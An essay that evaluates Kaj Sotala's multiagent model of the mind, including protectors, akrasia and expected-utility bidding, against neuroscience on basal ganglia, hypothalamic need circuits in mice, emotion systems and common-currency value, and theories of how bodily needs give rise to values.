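Researchers now widely accept that the basal ganglia have a role in basic action selection, according to Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, but they still disagree about what that role is. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, favours the view that they strengthen and weaken many motor pathways at once, and that the final selection happens in the midbrain and spinal cord. When an animal performs an action, the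 neurons that promote it and the neurons that oppose it are both active, which is hard to explain if the basal ganglia simply switch actions on and off. Damage to the basal ganglia also often disrupts the control of a movement without preventing the animal from starting it.

Sotala could accept either view, since signals for and against an action compete in both. The two mechanisms he uses are harder to reconcile. In the robot's lottery, a weak subsystem sometimes wins by luck, whereas in a winner-take-all contest the strongest bid always wins. The larger gap is between the systems neuroscientists have studied and the ones therapists describe. Evidence that feeding and escape compete for an animal's muscles doesn't show that a childhood fear of rejection sends its own bid.

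### Do the bids amount to expected utility?

Sotala claims that this competition carries out an implicit expected-utility calculation. To calculate the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In his account, a subsystem's bid reflects how probable it considers it that an action is the best one. The brain then gives the bid more or less weight depending on how important that subsystem's concern is in the situation. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be

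support for action a = w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(a) + …

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first subsystem gives to a being the best action, and w₁ is the weight of its bids.

Suppose one subsystem tracks Anna's need for company. It gives the café 0.9 and the sofa 0.1, with a weight of 2. Another tracks tiredness and gives the café 0.3 and the sofa 0.7, with a weight of 1. The café wins by 2.1 to 0.9. But if Anna also has a protector that dates from when her schoolfriends humiliated her, it might give the café 0.2 and the sofa 0.8, with a weight of 5. The sofa would then win by 4.9 to 3.1. Protectors carry heavy weights because, in Sotala's view, the system puts a high utility on avoiding what they guard against.

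The result resembles expected utility only loosely. A subsystem that is certain the café is slightly better makes the same bid as one that is certain it is far better, so the weights have to reflect how much the choice matters. Two protectors that respond to the same danger would count it twice. Sotala says only that the process does "something like" weighting probabilities by utility, and adds that evolution and culture shaped the weights to serve genetic fitness on average. Even a perfect calculation might therefore maximise something Anna doesn't care about.

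The claim is also hard to test. Whatever Anna does, someone can say afterwards that the bids for it must have carried more weight. Researchers could use the claim to make predictions only if they could measure the bids or the weights before she acted.

### Eric's protectors

Sotala's main example of how protectors accumulate is an invented man called Eric. He grows up in a home where disagreeing with people is unsafe, so he acquires a protector that makes him agreeable and submissive. This works while he is a child. As an adult he says yes to so many requests that he has no time for his own needs, but saying no still feels dangerous.

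Eric's planner may well work out the obvious solution, which is to refuse some of the requests. But the protector can overrule the planner, and the planner can't directly access what the protector is trying to prevent. So Eric acquires a second protector, which keeps him away from situations where people might ask him for things. When this fails, he ends up overcommitted again. A third protector then makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. He goes on saying yes, apologises when he fails to deliver, and eventually people stop asking him to do anything important.

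Each protector limits the harm done by the one before, but none removes the original fear. Sotala compares the result to a tower of spaghetti, like software that programmers have patched many times but never rewritten. He thinks most people manage tolerably well with these layers of protectors. Problems arise when life is so stressful that nearly any mistake brings punishment, or when someone moves into surroundings that the old protectors don't suit. One protector may then set off another until the person can no longer plan.

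The other way out is to revisit the original memory. If Eric recalls what happened at home and recognises that refusing a request no longer has those consequences, the first protector can become less active, and the later ones are needed less.

The third protector is the weakest part of Sotala's explanation. A man who takes on too much work will become exhausted whether or not a protector is giving him an excuse to refuse it. The explanation would be more convincing if Eric's exhaustion lifted once he felt safe to refuse work, even if his workload stayed the same.

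### Akrasia as disagreement

If nothing in Eric objected to a change, he would make it. For example, Sotala says that if someone pointed out a quicker order for his daily chores, he would say "oh" and adopt it. Akrasia does need explaining, and Sotala describes it as "subagent disagreement about what to do".

He gives three conditions for changing a behaviour. The mind as a whole must consider the new behaviour likely enough to be better. No heavily weighted subsystem, such as a protector, must block it. And the person needs enough slack in their life to try it.

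His example is looking at his phone when bored. He thinks he was better off when he let his mind wander, but the phone often shows him something interesting, and each success strengthens the habit. Suppose he wants to smile and notice pleasant sensations in his body instead. At first he will often look at his phone before he remembers the plan, which is why some programmes for changing behaviour start with several weeks of just noticing the habit. Once he notices the urge, more goal-directed subsystems can bid for the alternative. If the alternative turns out to be more pleasant, its own bids grow stronger until they can win without support from those subsystems.

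Sotala draws on a 2010 review by Redgrave and others of two ways the brain controls behaviour. Goal-directed control compares the likely results of actions and is flexible but slow, while habitual control responds quickly to cues. Long practice and stress both favour habit, and rats under chronic stress keep responding in the same way even when the outcome has lost its value. Sotala adds that the brain falls back on habit when the benefits of change are uncertain. For example, people may keep eating unhealthy food because it has tasted good every time and they know about its harms only from reading about studies.

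Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation of impatience. Sotala suggests that distant rewards count for less because they may never arrive. But a constant daily risk of losing a reward produces exponential discounting, so it doesn't explain Ainslie's reversals.

The thesis also implies a different account of akrasia. Davidson's man on the tram weighed everything up and judged that he should stay in his seat. Sotala would presumably say that only some of the man's subsystems reached that verdict, and that the whole system's verdict was to go back for the branch. But if a person's overall judgment is whichever verdict wins the competition, nobody ever acts against it. Sotala's account can explain why the man feels divided, but it leaves little room for calling him irrational.

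Because the planner is weak, it needs support from other subsystems. Imagining the results of exercise, for example, may activate subsystems that respond to strength or health, and their bids then count in favour of going for a run. Sotala quotes a similar example from *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky was growing sleepy while working on a problem when he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The thought made him angry, which kept him awake and working for a while, although Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort. Minsky describes this as his agency for Work using Anger to stop Sleep.

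Minsky argues that Work needed this roundabout method because direct control would be too dangerous. If Work could switch off Sleep, people would wear out their bodies, and if it could switch on Anger, they would fight all the time. A species whose members could turn off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections between agencies, so they use fantasies to influence each other instead.

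The argument gives a good reason why no subsystem should have unlimited control over the others. But subsystems could still have some direct control, because limiting it would also prevent the harm. For example, people can hold their breath at will, but not until they die.

### What the model rests on

The best-supported parts of Sotala's model are the general ones. Brain research supports the claims that systems compete for control of action, that the basal ganglia play some role in resolving this competition, and that habitual control differs from goal-directed control. Dehaene's book reports experimental evidence for a workspace. The machine learning papers show only that engineers have found separate fear models and blockers useful, which makes it plausible that similar mechanisms evolved.

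The evidence for exiles and protectors comes from what therapists and their clients report, and from Sotala's own experience. He took up the therapy because it predicted things he had already noticed in himself and his friends, and it helped him. When he looked for peer-reviewed evidence in 2019, he found little beyond pilot studies, and he advised caution. Later trials address whether the therapy helps people, but it could help them without describing their minds correctly.

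Introspection is a poor guide here, partly for a reason Sotala gives. If a narrator constructs explanations without seeing the subsystems, it might describe a divided mind as one person, or describe strong conflict as a cast of characters. For example, one drinker called the voice that told him to have another glass "Stan". Sotala has often been in severe conflict with himself, but his parts feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire. He suspects that people differ in how they picture such things, just as some novelists hear their characters speak and others don't.

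### The 2022 revision

Sotala later took a more modest view of the parts. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022), he writes that they are more than a metaphor but less literal than books on the therapy suggest. He describes them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times and that people can treat as if they were separate minds.

Sotala's example is a client with a "confuser" part, which confuses her whenever she thinks about something unpleasant. He thinks she probably once happened to become confused while she was uncomfortable, and the discomfort faded. A learning system in her brain then learned to produce confusion to bring relief. He doesn't believe that an agent in her brain is trying to confuse her. When a therapist asks her to talk to the confuser, she brings the prediction that confusion will bring relief into the workspace,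 where other subsystems can respond to it. If they have information about a better way to get relief, the rule that triggers the confusion can change. Sotala admits that he doesn't fully understand this step.

He also suggests that such a pattern includes a partial snapshot of the brain's state when the person learned it. If the client learned the trick at six, some of her feelings and ways of thinking from that age may return with it. In that sense, she would be talking to a six-year-old part of herself. He still recommends treating the part as a real child, because a memory of being alone can then become linked to the experience of someone caring.

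About a year later, he told a reader that his model had become more detailed but that he still agreed with the general picture. The index of his series, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, includes a later essay on Goodhart's law inside the human mind, and in July 2024 he posted another on indecision and internalised authority figures.

The revision matters most for protectors. A subagent that wanted to spare the client discomfort would look for another method when confusion stopped working, whereas a learned rule would keep producing confusion until further learning changed it. Eric's tower fits the idea of learned rules at least as well as that of subagents, since none of his protectors ever changes its own method and each new problem requires a new protector.

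## Does the brain have separate systems for separate needs?

The evidence on hunger and thirst is much stronger than the evidence for protectors, because neuroscientists can turn particular neurons on or off in a living mouse and watch what the mouse does. They usually use optogenetics, in which they alter chosen neurons to respond to light from an implanted fibre.

### Neurons for hunger, thirst and company

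Many of the relevant neurons are in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the state of the body. The best-studied ones promote hunger and are known as AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* recounts that when researchers destroyed these neurons in adult mice with a toxin, the mice stopped eating and died. Stimulating the neurons made well-fed mice eat as if they were starving.

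The neurons do more than trigger chewing. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated them in well-fed mice before any food was available. The mice ate voraciously when the food arrived, and the effect of the earlier stimulation lasted tens of minutes.

In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, while they stimulated the hunger neurons. Stimulation alone did not raise the average dopamine level, but it greatly increased the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine. The hunger neurons seem to act by reducing inhibition of the dopamine neurons, which received inhibitory signals about half as often after the stimulation. When the researchers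 suppressed the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Suppressing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference.

Like Balleine's rats, the mice had to learn from experience what the food was worth to them. Their dopamine response to a new chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew much larger once they had eaten some.

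Thirst depends on different neurons, including some that respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. Stimulating them makes a mouse drink even when it has had plenty of water.

The need for company may also have its own neurons. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, housed female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their former cagemates. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent interacting with the other mouse, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. One group of hypothalamic neurons became active during isolation and less active when the mice were reunited. Stimulating these neurons made mice living in a group seek more contact, and silencing them made isolated mice seek less. The mice also avoided a chamber where they received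 the stimulation, which suggests it was unpleasant. Neither food deprivation nor physical restraint activated the same neurons, so they were not responding to hardship in general.

These results are good evidence of separate mechanisms, but not of subagents. A group of neurons can become active when a mouse is alone and make contact more attractive without having any beliefs about how to find other mice.

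### Hunger against other motives

However, the mechanisms affect each other. In *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition* (2016), Burnett, Li and colleagues found that hunger could suppress thirst, anxiety, fear and interest in other mice. They made mice hungry by withholding food for 24 hours or by stimulating the AgRP neurons, then tested them in situations where hunger competed with another need. Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) describes the tests. Mice that were both hungry and thirsty ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. Hungry mice also spent more time in the exposed centre of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, if there was food there. Mice that had been living alone usually preferred a chamber with another mouse to one with food, but hunger shifted their preference towards the food.

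Hunger often suppressed the mice's other motives only when food was accessible. The results therefore don't fully support the conclusion of Michael Krashes, who led the study, that hunger may be at the top of a hierarchy of motives. How hungry an animal is also matters. According to the review *Balancing acts*, activating one group of hypothalamic neurons reduces eating in moderately hungry mice but not in very hungry ones, which may leave moderately hungry animals free to pursue social opportunities. In *Oxytocin facilitates social behavior of female rats via selective modulation of interneurons*, rats spent more time near another rat than near food overall, although a day without food made them more interested in the food.

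Hunger can also change social behaviour when there is nothing to eat. Female mice that have never had young usually ignore pups or care for them. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, a few hours without food made more of these females attack pups. The researchers traced this to a pathway from the AgRP neurons to a hypothalamic area involved in social behaviour, where the effect of hunger combined with that of the female's reproductive cycle.

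That pathway is a problem for any model in which subsystems influence each other only through a shared workspace, and it counts against Minsky's conclusion that evolution must have removed the direct connections between agencies. Mice still have at least one such connection, which can make an indifferent mouse violent.

### A mouse between food and water

Burnett and colleagues measured which motive prevailed overall, but not how an animal settles a conflict from one moment to the next. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem called Buridan's ass, in which a donkey, equally hungry and thirsty, starves halfway between food and water because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in nearly the same position.

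The researchers restricted the mice's food and water, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water and the other a salty liquid food. On two-thirds of trials, a smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse received a small drop from whichever spout it licked first. A different smell meant neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session, stopping when they were no longer hungry or thirsty. The main results come from 22 sessions with 15 mice.

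The mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. The pattern fits a process with about a 6% chance of switching at each choice, which would give runs of about 16 choices on average. Even when hunger and thirst were roughly equal, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. They did not choose at random. They also did not eat until they were full and then start drinking, as they would if one need always came first. If the stronger need always prevailed, they would have reduced that need until the two were equal and then alternated regularly, which they did not do either.

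A thirstier mouse was still more likely to choose water, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Richman and colleagues' measure of these needs is also a problem, because it partly consists of the choices it was supposed to explain. They defined a mouse's hunger at any moment as the amount of food it would go on to collect before it stopped.

Their optogenetic experiments avoid this problem because the researchers controlled when the thirst neurons were active. In two hungry mice, ten seconds of stimulation made a switch from food to water more likely but did not always cause one. When the mice did switch, they tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

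The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They focused on the second before each smell, when the mouse could not know which smell was coming or when. About 20% of the neurons already carried information about whether the mouse would next choose food or water. These neurons were spread across many regions, and their combined activity predicted the next choice accurately. The prediction became less reliable just before the mouse switched between food and water, so the activity did not just reflect the last reward.

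Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model borrowed from physics. They treat the brain's current goal as a ball on a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. In outline,

change in x = a × (downhill slope at x) + b × (random jolt)

Here x is the ball's position, a sets the strength of the slope, and b sets the strength of the jolts. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. A ball in the food hollow tends to stay there, so the mouse keeps eating. Each drop of food makes the hollow slightly shallower, and eventually a series of jolts carries the ball over the ridge. If b were too large, the mouse would keep switching between the spouts, and if it were too small, the mouse would get stuck at one of them.

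The model predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it has to wait between choices, even if its needs don't change. The mice behaved this way, though the predicted curve explained only about 41% of the variation in their switching. The model also predicts that stimulating the thirst neurons will sometimes move brain activity towards the pattern that precedes water choices, even with no spout in reach. Richman and colleagues found this in two mice. On their account, Buridan's ass would not starve, because it would already be leaning towards the food or the water before it had to choose, and random activity would break any tie.

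The recordings covered only a small part of the brain, so an unrecorded region might control the switches. Still, the results help in judging Sotala's model. In his lottery, two intentions with equal votes would each win half the time, so a mouse would repeat its last choice on only about half of the trials. The lottery would fit the results better if it gave the current winner extra votes, as Redgrave and colleagues thought a good selector should. The picture of separate subsystems also needs adjusting, because although hunger and thirst have separate sensors, the goal of getting food or water seems to be a state of a large network that both needs can influence.

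### Panksepp's seven emotional systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp extended the search for separate systems from bodily needs to emotions. He argued that mammals share seven emotional systems, which evolved long ago and depend on regions beneath the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

| System | What it leads an animal to do |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore and pursue resources |
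| RAGE | Attack, for instance to free itself |
| FEAR | Flee or freeze |
| LUST | Mate |
| CARE | Look after its young |
| PANIC | Call for its companions and try to rejoin them |
| PLAY | Chase and wrestle with others |

The systems on the list don't match needs one to one. The list leaves out hunger and thirst, and SEEKING serves almost every need, since a hungry animal and a lonely one both have to look for something.

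Panksepp relied heavily on electrical stimulation of the brain. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes his doctoral research, in which stimulation produced two kinds of attack in rats: an angry attack on another rat, and a quiet, predatory bite directed at a mouse. The rats would work to turn off the stimulation that caused the angry attack and to turn on the stimulation that caused the predatory one, so they apparently found the first state unpleasant and the second rewarding. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* mentions other experiments in which stimulation produced the laughter-like calls that animals make when they play.

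The systems overlap in the brain. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* assigns the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, to both SEEKING and PANIC. It also links PANIC to the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Liu and colleagues later found neurons that were active during isolation. This match gives Panksepp some support, although his evidence for PANIC came largely from the distress calls of young animals, while Liu and colleagues studied adults seeking contact.

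The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion has its own circuit. A frightened person may run, freeze or fight, and Barrett argues that no single pattern in the brain or body is common to all cases of fear. She thinks the brain constructs an emotion by using concepts learned from experience to interpret the body's sensations and the situation. Someone with a racing heart might feel fear before an operation and excitement before a concert. If she is right, brain stimulation reveals circuits for behaviours such as attack and flight, and scientists have named those circuits after human emotions.

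The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls criticises Panksepp for a different reason. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that fixed patterns of behaviour don't require emotions. An animal can flee automatically without any state that guides it towards a goal. Rolls classifies emotions by the reward or punishment involved, how it depends on what the animal does, and which actions are available, so he sees no reason to expect a short list of basic emotions.

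Panksepp's rat experiments partly answer Rolls. A rat that works to turn off the stimulation is doing more than carrying out a fixed pattern, because the stimulation has put it in a state it tries to end. But this doesn't show that the state is what people mean by anger, or that there are exactly seven systems, so Barrett's objection to the labels is harder to answer.

A model of many subsystems does not need emotion labels. It needs separate mechanisms that can push behaviour in different directions, and Barrett could accept that mammals have circuits for attack and for flight. But if she is right about emotions, we can't assume that a person's "angry part" corresponds to a single inherited mechanism, and two people's angry parts might have little in common.

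### Do different needs share a common currency?

Redgrave and colleagues thought a good selector would need a common currency, but that doesn't show the brain has one. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in a 2012 review that it does, and *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) sets out the imaging evidence. Activity in certain regions, mainly the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, increases with the expected value of what a person is offered. The same regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes. Their activity also helps predict what people will choose and how much of one good they will trade for another, such as how much money they would give up to look at an attractive face.

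Overlap of this kind doesn't prove that the brain uses a common currency. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that better rewards are also more salient, meaning they attract more attention and cause more arousal. In any study that used only rewards, a region that responded to salience alone would look much the same as one that tracked value.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) go further and argue that the brain may not compute economic values by default. An economic value, in this sense, measures how much an option is worth on a scale that covers all goods, and it doesn't depend on the other options. Researchers most often credit the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, with computing these values. Hayden and Niv accept that people have preferences and can calculate values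 when they need to.

Some of their evidence comes from recordings of single neurons. In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. This looks more like a signal of which option the animal preferred than of how much B was worth. Other neurons in the region become less active as value rises, and most show no relation to value. Since experiments usually offer only a few options, neurons that merely identify the options could appear to track their value by chance.

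Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode amounts of value, they should respond similarly to a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice and to a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

They also describe how a brain could choose well without putting a value on each option. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can strengthen an action when the result is better than expected and weaken it when worse. It may end up always taking the third action, with final strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These strengths are enough to choose correctly, but you can't tell from them that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

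An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn which option to favour in a pair, rather than what each option is worth. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. They seem to have carried their habit of favouring that option into the new choice, even though the rewarding one was worth more.

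Sripada replies that such a learner still needs a common currency. To know which actions to strengthen, it has to add up all the rewards that follow an action, which may include both food and safety, and it can do so only on a single scale. The brain may therefore use the currency while forming a habit, even if it doesn't use it at the moment of choice. This is a good reply, and Hayden and Niv partly anticipate it by accepting that learning from a sum of future rewards presupposes some common scale of reward. But Sripada also concedes a good deal, because the original idea was that people compare the values of their options when they choose.

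Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled the question. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the region altered choices, as evidence that the values encoded there help to cause choices. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off the inner part of the region did not change choices.

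If the brain does use a common currency when it chooses, researchers might be able to measure the bids of the subsystems in Sotala's model on that scale before a person acts, which would make the model easier to test.

If there is no such currency, subsystems could still settle their conflicts. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Each scout roughly judges one site based on a few features, and the sites compete for more scouts until one has enough support. No bee works out the full value of any site. Anna's brain might do something similar. But then her choices could depend on which options were in front of her, and there might be no fact about how much sleep her friendships are worth. Sotala's claim that the competition among subsystems approximates an expected-utility calculation would be harder to defend.

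Sripada's distinction allows for a third possibility, in which a single scale of reward shapes each subsystem's habits over the years, but the subsystems don't compare amounts on that scale when they compete. This seems to fit the current evidence best. It would also explain how Anna could have sensible habits overall and still make choices that no consistent set of values would produce.

### From mice to people

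The basic machinery for hunger and thirst is probably similar in mice and people, since the hypothalamus is an old structure and both species have to regulate food and water. But a mouse with its head held still, choosing between drops of liquid, has fewer ways to settle a conflict between needs than a person does. Anna can eat on the bus, arrange to meet her friends on Saturday, or decide that she has been putting her own comfort first too often.

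Liu and colleagues' study of isolated mice is the closest comparison for belonging. The mice preferred a group to a single companion and were less interested than usual in new mice, which suggests they wanted more than stimulation. But they relied on touch to detect company, and an hour of company satisfied them. A person can feel lonely in a crowded room or be comforted by a letter. Human loneliness depends heavily on what people believe about their relationships, and the mouse experiments were not designed to study beliefs.

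The evidence from people is more limited. The review *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* reports that lonelier people show more activity in the ventral striatum when they look at people close to them. This fits the idea that an unmet need for company makes company more rewarding, just as hunger makes food more rewarding. But this is only a correlation, and lonelier people might differ in other ways that affect how they respond to faces.

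Status is even less like hunger. None of these experiments identified neurons that track a lack of status, as others track a lack of food or company, and it isn't clear what the equivalent of a full stomach would be. Status also depends on comparison with others, so a person can lose it because a colleague gets promoted, without anything happening to their own body. People might have a dedicated system for status, or they might learn to want it because it has brought them food, safety and friends. The results on hunger and thirst don't favour either explanation.

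## How could needs give rise to values?

Liu and colleagues' mice sought company after days alone, and an hour of it satisfied them. Anna would visit an old friend in hospital even if she expected the visit to leave her miserable. A theory that derives her loyalty from a need like the mice's has to explain how a deficit in the body produces reward, how reward leads people to care about something as abstract as loyalty, and why they go on caring when the reward stops.

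### From deficit to reward

Programmers who use reinforcement learning decide what earns a reward, such as points in a video game, but nothing outside an animal assigns rewards to its experiences. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations like any others, so the brain has to work out for itself how good they are.

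Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a solution in 2014, called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and energy near certain set points. In their model, drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks. A simple version adds up the squares of the deficits:

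drive = hunger² + thirst²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's hunger is 4 and its thirst is 2, so its drive is 4² + 2² = 20. A unit of food lowers hunger to 3 and drive to 13, so the food is worth 7. A unit of water lowers thirst to 1 and drive to 17, so the water is worth 3, and the animal should eat. But each unit of food makes the next one less valuable. When hunger has fallen to 1, another unit of food is worth only 1, while water is still worth 3. Once hunger reaches 0, eating another unit takes the animal past its set point and is worth −1.

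Squaring the deficits also makes the animal favor mixtures. If hunger and thirst are both 4, two units of food give a reward of 12, but one unit of food and one of water give 14. The animal also can't gain by starving itself to make its next meal more rewarding. It loses 16 as its hunger rises from 0 to 4, then gains 16 by eating until its hunger returns to 0. Since later rewards count for less, it ends up worse off.

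The model fits the finding that stimulating a mouse's hunger neurons increases its dopamine response to food. But a similar idea from the 1940s, Clark Hull's drive reduction theory, lost favour because animals also work for rewards that reduce no deficit. They keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Saccharin is easier to explain, because the brain may estimate nourishment from taste, and a sweetener would make that estimate too high. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking another bite of dessert when full. If so, reducing deficits is one of several sources of reward.

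### Set points for things the body doesn't monitor

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn further set points, for instance for financial stability, professional status or moral worth. They describe a student choosing a career. She can't compare the total reward of every life open to her, so she picks the goal of becoming a lawyer and then does things that bring her closer to it, such as studying for her exams and turning down some invitations.

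Some behaviour looks like an attempt to meet a need. Taxi drivers who can vary their hours tend to stop once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay well. In an experiment by Juechems and others, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. When choosing which animals to add, they gave about equal weight to how many were on offer and to which kind they were short of. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked the imbalance, and activity in another tracked how far a choice corrected it.

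The zoo experiment shows that people can pursue a balance between two goods, and that the brain tracks their progress. But the payment rule determined what they had to balance, so the experiment can't show where people's own set points come from.

The main gap in the theory is how needs could give rise to values. If reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose the goal for its reward. Innate set points avoid this problem for food and water, but nobody is born with a set point for practising law. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs may produce simple goals, which then require more complex ones. The student might need food, and therefore money, and therefore a job. But this makes law a means, so she should lose interest in it if she inherits a fortune. Some students would, but others would still want to be lawyers. Juechems and Summerfield also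 mention the influence of friends and advertising, and admit that they don't know how people set their goals.

### From reward to learned values

An older theory starts with more than bodily needs, which makes it easier to explain how needs could give rise to values. George Edgin Pugh, who designed computerised decision systems, compares them with the brain in *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (1979). In his theory, primary values are innate sensations such as pain, hunger, joy and shame. People derive secondary values from these, including rules of thumb, ethical principles and personal ideals.

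Pugh thinks people need secondary values because they can't trace every consequence of an action to the pain or joy it will eventually cause. A child who has been scorned for several lies can simply learn to be honest. People also take many secondary values from their society. Children want others to admire them, so they readily adopt the standards by which adults judge people. Pugh thinks the desire for admiration could survive natural selection because groups attacked or expelled members who ignored what others thought of them. Too much concern for others' opinions would also be harmful, since it would make people too willing to sacrifice themselves.

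Sotala gives a more detailed account of how a brain might store such values. A learner has to recognise which situations are alike to avoid learning about each one from scratch. Suppose one state brings a reward, and four other states each lead to it in a single step. Sotala expects the learner to develop a concept that covers those four states because they all lead to the reward. Similarly, a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games could have similar internal representations of two Space Invaders screens that looked different, if their expected scores were similar.

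Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind, which generalize across situations where a person has been rewarded. "Friendship" might cover Anna's evenings at the café, a phone call during a bad week and a lift to the airport. The brain attaches a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, called affect, to these concepts, and this affect at least partly encodes the brain's value function. People then come to value the concept, and the situations it covers, for their own sake.

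If feelings encode a value function, they should spread from a source of reward or punishment to whatever leads to it. Sotala finds this pattern in phobias. Someone afraid of snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest one. The feelings should also depend on a creature's condition, and Sotala cites an experiment with rats that normally disliked intensely salty tastes. When these rats became short of salt, they wanted it before they had tasted it in that state, whereas Balleine's rats had to learn from experience. A theory of values therefore has to allow for a change in need to alter an animal's wants either directly or only through new experience.

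Sotala's theory allows for rewards that don't come from a bodily deficit. According to the appraisal theories of emotion he uses, people feel sad when they judge that they have permanently lost something valuable, such as a parent or a first love. If sadness is punishing, they can learn to value whatever prevents such losses. An animal might also enjoy playing when play meets no present need. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to improve their evolutionary fitness in the first half of their lives. The agents did best if they found it rewarding during that time to practise simple skills that they would need later.

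The theory is less convincing for values that people reach by reasoning. Sotala notes that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas, favouring whatever produces the best total outcome. He concedes that his account would not have predicted this.

### Why would a means become an end?

A value function alone can't explain why people value anything for its own sake, because its estimate of something's value should fall once that thing stops leading to reward. Sotala doesn't explain why some concepts still keep their appeal while others lose it.

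Pugh mostly avoids this problem because he thinks people always judge their secondary values by their primary ones. In his view, however firmly people hold a principle, they ultimately test it by whether it leads to outcomes that feel good. He argues from engineering that a designer can't let a decision system change its own ultimate criteria, because the new ones would almost certainly fail to serve the designer's objectives. But evolution, unlike a designer, has no objectives to protect. It could have produced people whose learned values no longer depend on their primary ones, as long as those people left enough descendants.

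Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, suggests why needs might give rise to values. He starts with basic values, which are experiences with an inbuilt feeling, such as eating, pain or other people's esteem. Contextual values are things that predict basic values in a particular setting, such as a token that a laboratory animal can exchange for food. An ultimate value is an abstract rule or goal that leads to basic values in many settings.

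Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. His choice would change how he acts on the battlefield, in the palace and in the agora, the public square. Rigoli gives each action a number, which is the chance that it brings a rewarding experience.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy, 0.9 | Flee, 0.2 | Flee, 0.2 |
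| Palace | Motivate the nobles, 0.4 | Talk to philosophers, 0.4 | Drink, 0.6 |
| Agora | Parade, 0.9 | Talk to philosophers, 0.5 | Court women, 0.3 |

Suppose Alexander expects to spend half his time in the palace and a quarter in each of the other places. His average chance of reward is then 0.65 for conquest, about 0.43 for luxury and 0.38 for philosophy, so he chooses conquest. In Rigoli's theory, he now pursues conquest everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. He doesn't need to know that he chose it for the admiration and other basic values it brings.

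Following one goal everywhere makes choices simpler. Alexander doesn't have to decide in each setting what is worth wanting, and can concentrate on how to get it. As long as the goal is usually a good one, the effort he saves outweighs what he loses by following it in the palace.

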